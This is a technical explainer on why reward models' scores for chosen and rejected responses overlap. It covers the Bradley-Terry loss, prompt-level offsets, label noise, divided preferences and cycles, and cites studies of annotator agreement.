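# Why reward models give preferred and rejected responses overlapping scores

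## What a reward model's scores are and what it means for them to overlap

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score, as a substitute for human judgement. Companies that build chatbots need judgements of far more responses than people could read, so they collect a limited number from people, train a reward model on them and use it to grade the rest. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

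The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Even after training on many such pairs, a reward model often leaves no clear gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, reports how a model it describes as strong scored 985 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen responses averaged 4.25 and the rejected ones 1.60, but the scores in each group had a standard deviation of more than 3, so the two groups overlapped substantially.

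Whether anything is wrong with such a model depends on where the overlap comes from, and the averages alone can't settle that.

### How comparisons become scores

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label. The label records which response an annotator preferred (the chosen response) and which they didn't (the rejected response). Some datasets use an AI judge instead of an annotator.

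The network starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer normally converts its internal state into probabilities for the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, removed that layer and trained the network to output one number. The method has changed little since. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. The network scores each response separately, together with the prompt, so the calculation of one response's score doesn't use the other response. The two scores are compared only in the training loss.

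That loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The model assigns each item a positive strength p and assumes that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as the exponential of a score turns this into

P(chosen preferred) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

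The function σ is the logistic function, and it squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Put another way, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. Training then minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(score gap)

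over all the labelled pairs.

In an invented example, the prompt is a request to explain rainbows to a six-year-old, and the annotator preferred the shorter of two answers. The reward model currently gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the implied probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the gap would have been −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, which here means raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected one's.

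Adding 10 to both scores raises the chosen answer from 1.2 to 11.2 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 10.4. The gap is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37, because the loss depends only on the gap. Most of the confusion about overlapping scores comes from this fact.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways developers use a reward model's scores once it is trained. They use the scores as the signal in reinforcement learning, where the policy (the language model under training) learns to produce responses that score well. They also use them to select examples for further training, and to answer users by sampling several responses and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. People also average the scores over many prompts to compare chatbots. Some of these uses compare responses to different prompts, which the loss above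 never does.

### Paired overlap and pooled overlap

People use the word "overlap" for two different things.

Paired overlap means that the reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt nearly the same score, or scores the rejected response higher. In the UltraFeedback run that Interconnects published, the rejected response scored at least as high in about 24% of the pairs. In those pairs, the model disagrees with the label on the same comparison that the training loss covers, though the label is sometimes wrong.

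Pooled overlap is overlap between two histograms, one showing the scores of all the chosen responses in the dataset, across every prompt, and the other showing the scores of all the rejected responses. Paired overlap will produce pooled overlap, but so can something else.

The reason is the invariance in the rainbow example, which holds for each prompt separately. Eisenstein and colleagues show that adding any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt x to a reward model r(x, y), where y is the response, changes neither the training loss nor the order of any pair. The loss therefore doesn't determine the general level of the scores for each prompt, called the prompt offset, and a trained model can settle at 6 for one prompt and at −2 for another. In the rainbow pair, the gradient pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with the same force, 0.31, so it doesn't push their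 sum in either direction.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response to a request for a birthday limerick a score of 6 and the rejected response a 5. For a question about inheritance tax, it gives the chosen response −1 and the rejected response −2. The model ranks both pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 in each, but the rejected limerick scores 6 points higher than the chosen tax answer.

The same thing happens across many prompts. Suppose the prompt offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and each chosen response scores exactly 1 point higher than the rejected response to the same prompt. The reward model then orders every pair correctly. In the pooled histograms, however, the chosen and rejected scores form two bell curves, each with standard deviation 3, whose centres are only 1 point apart. The curves share about 87% of their area. If we compare a random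 chosen response with a random rejected response to a different prompt, the difference between their scores is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24, so the chosen response scores higher only about 59% of the time.

The histograms barely change if the reward model in this example gets much worse. Suppose the gaps vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 around the same mean of 1, with the variation split evenly and independently between the two responses. The model now gets 31% of the pairs wrong instead of none. Yet the shared area of the histograms only rises from 87% to 88%, and the chance that a randomly chosen preferred response outscores a randomly chosen rejected one only falls from 59% to 58%. With offsets this large, a pooled histogram is close to useless for testing whether the model can tell a better response from a worse one.

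In the original version of the example, where every gap equals 1, removing the offsets would give all the chosen responses a score of 0.5 and all the rejected ones −0.5. The overlap would vanish without changing the order of any pair. Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models by taking, for instance, the median of their scores, which isn't meaningful if the models have different offsets. They therefore added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. The InstructGPT researchers made a weaker correction by shifting all scores by one constant, so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. This shifts both histograms by the same amount and leaves their overlap unchanged.

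Some kinds of training data can also fix the offsets. A reward model trained on absolute ratings of single responses, instead of on pairs, has to match the level of the ratings as well as the differences between them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the offsets relative to one another, but standard preference datasets don't contain them.

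### How large the prompt-level differences are

Trained models appear to have the offsets that the loss permits. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings of helpfulness, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45% to 65% for eighteen different scorers and 26% for the human ratings. The scores therefore vary across prompts much more than the human ratings do, and that alone will make pooled histograms of such scores overlap heavily.

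Some of this spread is meaningful, because some prompts are easier than others and a model that scores the responses to them higher may be right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then keeping the top 30% of all responses. The subtraction can't change the order within any prompt, yet for all six models the responses they kept had lower human ratings than the top 30% by original score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, and the scores still clustered by the original prompt. Part of the common level must therefore come from what the responses to a prompt share, such as their topic, rather than from the prompt text, but this part still cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

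The offsets can be partly predicted from the prompt, which would not be possible if they were arbitrary. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) drew 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, averaged the reward model's scores for each prompt, and fitted a linear model to predict this average from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. On held-out prompts, the prediction explained between 46% and 59% of the variance for one reward model, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They speculate that this is because preference datasets hold many prompts with only a few responses each, which may favour a single scale that carries over from prompt to prompt.

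A chatbot that grades responses directly, without Bradley-Terry training for the task, shows the pattern too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its grades and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The correlation between the grades and the reference labels was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. A scorer can therefore agree fairly well with a reference about which prompts get good answers, but much less well about which answer to a given prompt is better.

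### Measures of separability

Separability is how far apart a reward model scores better and worse responses, relative to the spread of the scores. Several metrics each measure part of it.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs with a positive score gap, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, made it the basis of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Random scores would earn 50%.

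The mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps takes their size into account. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, this ratio determines the pairwise accuracy. A ratio of 1 corresponds to 84% accuracy and a ratio of 0.5 to 69%.

For the pooled scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a chosen response drawn at random from the whole dataset outscores a rejected response drawn at random, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The overlap coefficient is the area shared by the two pooled distributions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

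| Measure | Value in the worked example (all gaps equal to 1) | Changes with prompt offsets? | Changes when all scores double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | No | No |
| Mean gap | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mean gap ÷ standard deviation of gaps | Undefined, as the gaps don't vary | No | No |
| AUC of pooled scores | 0.59 | Yes | No |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.87 | Yes | No |

The last column matters when comparing two reward models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes the mean gap, the standard deviation of the scores and the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, doubling a gap of 0.8 raises the probability from 69% to 83%. The rankings and the other measures in the table stay the same. A larger raw gap therefore doesn't show better separation unless the spread is also known. Lambert and colleagues found that the score distributions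 of different reward models vary widely in size and shape, with few resembling a bell curve and even fewer centred on zero. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) accounts for the difference in scale by normalising scores within each prompt before any comparison.

In the UltraFeedback run, the two models' scores have similar enough spreads to compare the models directly. The strong model had a mean gap of 2.64 and a pairwise accuracy of 76%. An older model from the OpenAssistant project, with nearly the same standard deviations, had a mean gap of 0.82 and an accuracy of 59%. If the strong model's scores were normal, its AUC would be about 0.72 and its overlap coefficient about 0.67, so even a decent reward model's histograms for preferred and rejected responses can share two-thirds of their area. Interconnects also suggests that models with small gaps are more sensitive to numerical noise, such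 as the tiny differences from processing more pairs at once. That sounds plausible, although in the runs it published, both models' accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

### Candidate causes

The scores of chosen and rejected responses could overlap for five reasons. The two responses may be of similar quality, in which case a small gap is correct. The labels may contain noise, meaning choices that the same annotator would reverse on careful reflection, and this noise shrinks the score gaps that minimize the loss. Annotators may have different preferences, such as for a short answer or a thorough one, but the model gives each response only one score. The reward model may miss a difference in quality that careful annotators agree on. Finally, prompt offsets may spread scores so widely across prompts that the pooled histograms overlap even when the model ranks every pair correctly.

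## What the training loss predicts about score gaps

All the candidate causes except prompt offsets affect the score gap within a pair. Their expected effects can be calculated from the training loss, starting from an ideal case with unlimited labels and a network that can give any response any score.

### The gap that minimises the loss

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share p of the labels favours A. Let g be A's score minus B's. A label for A adds −log σ(g) to the loss and a label for B adds −log σ(−g), so the average loss on the pair is

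L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

The slope of this function is σ(g) − p. While σ(g) is below p, widening the gap lowers the loss, and once σ(g) is above p, widening it further raises the loss. The minimum therefore lies where σ(g) = p, which gives

g = log(p / (1 − p)).

The training loss is lowest when the gap between two responses' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 75% majority gives 1.10, and a 99% majority gives 4.60. If annotators split almost evenly between two responses, the reward model minimises its loss by giving them almost the same score.

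Even a perfectly trained model produces some negative score gaps, and therefore paired overlap, whenever the labels aren't unanimous. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, the model scores A 1.10 higher. In the quarter of the labelled pairs where the annotator chose B, the chosen response therefore scores 1.10 lower than the rejected one.

### Labels with errors

Let p now be the share of annotators who would prefer A on careful reflection, and suppose that each label flips at random with probability e. The labels for A then come from two groups: annotators who prefer A and label correctly, p(1 − e), and annotators who prefer B and slip, (1 − p)e. Together they make up

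p′ = p + e(1 − 2p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The flips multiply the majority's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, the majority of labels still favors the same response, so the ideal gap shrinks but keeps its sign.

If everyone prefers A and no labels are flipped, the ideal gap is infinite. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces it to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and flipping 25% reduces it to 1.10. At a flip rate of e, no pair can have an ideal gap wider than log((1 − e)/e), so flips compress wide gaps much more than narrow ones. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap for a 99% preference drops from 4.60 to 2.11, while the gap for a 60% preference drops from 0.41 to 0.32.

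The flip rate is rarely known, but agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate. Suppose two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, every pair has a better response, and each annotator independently finds it with the same probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.726, which gives a = 0.836 and an ideal gap of log(0.836/0.164) = 1.63. If the annotators instead tend to make the same mistakes, for example because a confident tone misleads both, they agree more often than independent annotators with the same accuracy would, and the calculation overstates how often they are right.

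Flips needn't shrink the fitted gaps if the formula allows for them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, assume that a chooser picks at random with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that

P(A preferred) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(g).

This is the same as flipping labels at rate α/2. If the estimate of α is right, g is the gap that unflipped labels would have produced.

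Another option is to change the loss. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks and a driving game with the loss 1 − tanh(kg), where g is the score gap and k is a constant. They prove that, as k grows, flipped labels at any rate below one half leave the best reward function unchanged. The standard loss lacks the symmetry that their proof needs. The drawback of their loss is that its optimum does not depend on the size of the majority. Averaged over the labels of a single pair, the loss is 1 − (2p − 1) tanh(kg), which keeps falling as the gap widens for any p above one half, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Under the standard loss, the gap also reflects how many labels favoured each response, which is why noise shrinks it.

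### Responses of similar quality

In many datasets, both responses in a pair come from the same language model and are often similar. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, measured on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference between two random responses then has a standard deviation of 0.71 and an average size of 0.56. Under the formula, people would pick the better response about 63% of the time, averaged over all pairs. The labels would look very noisy even if every annotator was careful and had the same lasting tastes.

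*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that the quality of the labels depends on the annotators' discernment and the spread of quality together. In its model, an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(β × quality difference), where β measures discernment. Doubling β has exactly the same effect as doubling the spread. With β at 1 and a standard deviation of 1, annotators label 72.5% of pairs correctly. (The paper gives 67.5% for this case, which is the value for a difference with half the variance.)

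The paper also tested how near ties affect training. The experiment used ten responses to each prompt, scored by an existing reward model whose scores were treated as the true ones. One set of training pairs contained the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, and another contained the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to select better responses than the language model gave by default. Randomly drawn pairs had an average score difference close to that of the middle-ranked pairs, so near ties are probably common in ordinary preference data, at least where one model writes both responses.

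### Divided preferences

If 60% of annotators want a short answer and 40% want a thorough one, the score gap that minimizes the training loss is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap is the same whether both sides barely care or the minority finds the short answer useless, because each annotator's choice doesn't record how strongly they felt.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses an example like the following to prove that no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so A is better on average. Both populations produce labels split 50/50. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for both populations,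 so it gets one wrong.

Labels on a single pair can't distinguish disagreement among annotators from labeling errors either. A 60/40 split could come from a lasting difference in taste or from a unanimous preference with 40% of the labels flipped by mistake, and the ideal gap is 0.41 in both cases. More pairs don't fully solve the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that binary comparisons can't identify the mix of annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

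| Situation | Share of labels for the favoured response | Ideal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees, no flips | 100% | Infinite |
| Everyone agrees, 10% flips | 90% | 2.20 |
| Two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, independent errors | 83.6% | 1.63 |
| Everyone agrees, 25% flips | 75% | 1.10 |
| Quality differs by 0.56 | 64% | 0.56 |
| Preferences split 60/40, no flips | 60% | 0.41 |
| Preferences split 60/40, 10% flips | 58% | 0.32 |

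### The ceiling on accuracy

The share of labels favouring each response also limits pairwise accuracy. If a share p of labels favours response A over response B, a reward model that ranks A higher matches a random label with probability p, and one that ranks B higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The highest expected accuracy on a dataset with one label per pair is therefore the mean of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs.

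If half the pairs have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.55, the accuracy ceiling is (0.9 + 0.55)/2 = 72.5%. A reward model that ordered every pair the way most annotators do would still disagree with 27.5% of the labels. The strong model in the Interconnects run reached 76% accuracy on UltraFeedback, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model is close to its ceiling or far below it.

The ceiling depends on how the test labels were made as well as on the responses. If each test label were the majority vote of three independent annotators, the better-liked response would win 97.2% of the time on the first half of the pairs and 57.5% on the second, and the ceiling would rise to 77.3%. Most of the gain comes from the clear pairs, because when annotators split 55/45, a majority of three is only slightly more likely than a single annotator to pick the better-liked response.

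### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model gives each response a single score, so the gaps between pairs depend on each other. A's gap over C must equal A's gap over B plus B's gap over C. If the shares in the labels imply gaps that don't add up this way, the model can't reach the ideal gap on every pair.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analyzed this case, using the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't in the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator was told to apply, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They assume unlimited labels, equally many for every pair of responses, and a model that can assign any scores. They also add a small penalty on the squared scores so that the loss always has a minimum. They prove that, under these assumptions, the trained model ranks responses by their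 Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the whole set.

The theorem follows from the slope of the loss. Write s_a for the score of response a, p(a, c) for the share of labels that favour a over c, and λ for the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, every response a satisfies

λ s_a + Σ_c σ(s_a − s_c) = Σ_c p(a, c),

where the sums run over all responses and a comparison of a response with itself counts as ½ on both sides. The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side is a function of s_a that is the same for every response and always increases. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

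The result can contradict the majority. In an example from their proofs, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the others at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the others at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Response a therefore wins 60% of the labels against both b and c, while b wins 90% against c. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so b gets the highest score, even though most annotators prefer a to b and a has the highest average value. Solving the equations without the penalty puts b about 0.15 above a, whereas the ideal gap for that pair on its own would be 0.41 in a's favour. The two scores are close together and in the wrong order, even though the annotators labelled carefully and there is enough data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, lists the same weakness, that a Borda count can pass over an option that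 beats every other option head to head.

The reversal happens because annotators are divided about a and mostly agree about b. Siththaranjan and colleagues show, however, that if hidden context acts on every response like independent noise from the same distribution, the scores do rank the responses by average value, under mild conditions. They also show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings. Percentiles can't exceed 100, so an annotator who cares enormously about a response can't raise its Borda count much more than one who merely likes it best.

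Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant, the ideal gap is −1.39. The gap would be the same even if the people behind the other 20% needed the information to afford college.

The researchers tested the theory on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which criterion applied, and reward models learned to use that clue. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. They then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A reward model trained on helpfulness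 labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Mixing criteria can therefore have this effect, but because of the relabelling, the experiment probably exaggerates how much hidden context the original dataset contains.

Ordinary preference data also differ from the theorem's assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* notes that each response usually appears in only one comparison. The compromise then comes through generalisation rather than directly from a third response, because a network that scores similar responses similarly will carry a preference from one comparison over to others.

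### Objections to the Bradley-Terry assumption

The loss on a single pair is lowest when the score gap equals the log odds of the labels, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters when one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once, and most of the criticism applies to that case.

The choice of the logistic function matters less. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives it by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true quality of each response, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's model, which is older. If the two models are scaled to give the same score gap for a 60% majority, the gap for a 90% majority is 2.05 under Thurstone's model and 2.20 under the logistic model. For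 a 99% majority, the gaps are 3.72 and 4.60 respectively. The choice of model somewhat changes the wide gaps but not which response is favoured.

Cycles are a more serious problem. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and by symmetry the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The ideal gap for each pair alone is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the model gives a gap of 0, so someone reading the scores would conclude that people are indifferent.

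*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's choices if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This second result depends on how the paper assumes people rank responses. In its ranking model, each labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to a positive weight, then picks the next from those remaining in the same way, until all are ranked. A random labeller then ranks response i above response j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel, and in the whole population there would be none, apart from exact ties. The theorem also covers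 only whether at least one cycle exists among very many responses, so it doesn't establish how many pairs of practical interest are affected.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The researchers tested whether any single set of scores with independent random noise could explain such patterns, and rejected this in nearly all cases, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed.

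This is evidence against the assumption for labels from AI judges, although none of the four tasks involves judging responses to a prompt. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model has several consistent rankings and switches between them. Differences in values can't fully explain this, since several models needed two or more rankings even for city populations, which have a right answer.

Some researchers therefore replace the single score with a network that takes both responses at once. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one version, the General Preference Model, in which swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the output. Its outputs can form cycles, where it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Such a model doesn't score responses individually, so it has no score distributions to overlap, but developers can't use it directly when they need a score for one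 response.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to pick the best one, so its scores can be any increasing transformation of the true quality. By this standard, narrow gaps are harmless as long as their signs are right. This defence of reward models doesn't apply when the population's preferences form a cycle, since no right order exists, and it doesn't cover uses that depend on the size of the scores, such as averaging them.

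### Too few labels

With limited data, a reward model has to estimate the ideal gap, and errors in the estimate matter most where the gap is small. Showing that a response with 55% support is the favourite, by a margin of two standard errors, takes about 400 labels on that pair, while a response with 90% support needs about six. Most preference datasets provide one label per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

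A reward model compensates for missing labels by using evidence from similar responses. The same paper proves that, if quality varies smoothly with the features the network sees, the estimated gaps approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Its error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an even split and about 21 for a 95% majority, so the guarantee on the size of a gap is weakest for lopsided pairs. But these pairs also have larger gaps, which take larger errors to reverse. An error of 0.3 can reverse a gap of 0.2, but an error of 1 cannot reverse a gap of 3.

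A reward model can order a large share of close pairs wrongly and still match single labels almost as often as a perfect model. In the earlier dataset, where half the pairs are at 90% and half at 55%, the ideal gaps are 2.20 and 0.20. If the estimated gaps have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model almost never reverses a clear pair but reverses 34% of the close ones. Its accuracy against single labels falls only from 72.5% to 70.8%, because reversing a 55/45 pair lowers expected accuracy on that pair by only ten percentage points.

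### One hard label per pair

The score gap that minimizes the training loss for a pair is finite only if the labels include preferences for both responses. If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favor of the chosen response, but never reaches zero.

The size of the gaps depends on how finely the network can distinguish pairs. Suppose annotators compared a concise answer with a rambling one in a hundred similar pairs and chose the concise answer in 60. If the network scores all hundred pairs alike, a gap of 0.41 in favour of concise answers minimises the loss. If it is flexible enough to memorise each pair, it can lower the loss further by widening all hundred gaps, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other. The wide gaps then reflect memorised labels, including any that annotators got wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites a related objection by Azar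 and colleagues, who found that methods that train a language model directly on preferences can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

In practice, gaps stop growing because training ends or because a penalty limits large scores. The gradient that widens a gap has size σ(−gap), which is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so growth slows and the final gap depends on when training ends. With the penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, the gap for a single pair settles where λ × gap/2 = σ(−gap). The same label gives a gap of 2.1 with λ = 0.1 and 3.9 with λ = 0.01. The size of the gaps on training pairs is therefore poor evidence of how strongly people preferred one response to the other.

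### Telling a correct small gap from a faulty one

A small gap is correct when the annotator population is close to evenly split, whether because the responses are equally good or because people want different things. If people want different things, the gap reflects the split but not how much each side cares. When flipped labels shrink a gap, the model fits the labels correctly but understates the preference behind them, though it still ranks the responses in the right order. The model is wrong if most annotators would choose the same response and it scores the two alike or ranks them the other way. It may have failed to detect the difference, had too little data, or compromised to fit other comparisons.

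Held-out pairs can show whether a reward model's score gaps fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Among pairs whose scores differ by about 0.41, annotators should choose the higher-scored response about 60% of the time. A rate of 75% would mean the gaps are too small, and a rate of 52% would mean the gaps are too large.

A reward model can pass this check and still give the wrong score gaps. In the dataset with half its pairs at 90% and half at 55%, a model might always rank the favoured response higher but be unable to tell clear pairs from close ones. It then minimises its loss by giving every pair the same gap, log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97. Annotators choose the higher-scored response 72.5% of the time, exactly as the formula predicts, and accuracy is as high as it can be. Yet the gap is less than half its ideal size on the clear pairs and almost five times too large on the close ones. The average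 loss is 0.59 instead of the ideal 0.51. Calculating that ideal value requires knowing how annotators split on each pair, which takes several labels for the same two responses.

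## Studies of annotators: how often people disagree, and why

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't show how people split over the two responses. Some teams have had several people judge the same pairs, usually to check label quality, and their results show how often people disagree and give some idea why.

### Agreement rates

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two people pick the same response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper of 2022, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). OpenAI hired a second group to check whether the results held for people who had produced no training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The training labellers had passed a screening test,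 worked from detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

Anthropic's figure from the same year, about 63%, measures agreement between its researchers and crowd workers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls this agreement poor and explains that the company chose its workers for the quality and variety of their conversations and did not filter them on agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, and 72.6% is a little under halfway.

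The researchers who set such tasks don't agree with each other much more often than labellers do. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, two researchers agreed 73% of the time, and two labellers 72%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeller's skill and the difficulty of the comparison. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries that the same model had written with a high degree of randomness. These figures exclude pairs where either person was indifferent, and including those pairs would probably have lowered agreement.

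More recent figures are higher, though they come from different tasks. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, and cites 60% to 75% for earlier work. AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90%. If errors were independent, the calculation that gives an ideal score gap of 1.63 for 72.6% agreement would give 2.06 for 80% and 2.89 for 90%. But AI annotators may share habits that lead them to the same errors, which would make their labels look more accurate than they are.

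*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted Cohen's kappa above 0.8 in every part of its dataset. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, and the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The older HelpSteer2 has a weighted kappa of only 0.389, but that value includes pairs that the public release omits because annotators disagreed so much about them. Discarding such pairs raises kappa without making anyone agree more, so the two values are comparable only if both teams treated these pairs the same way.

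Three labels on a pair can only show a split of 3–0 or 2–1. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs, ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. Annotators often disagreed, and most pairs were closer to an even split than to full agreement. Requests with a right answer would presumably divide people less. Even 25 labels give only a rough estimate. If 60% of people favour a response, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, and the range from 50% to 70% corresponds to an ideal score gap of 0 to 0.85.

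### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree, using the individual judgements behind two datasets previously published only with merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Every annotator chose the better response or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated the two responses separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between the two ratings as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

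"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" classes a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

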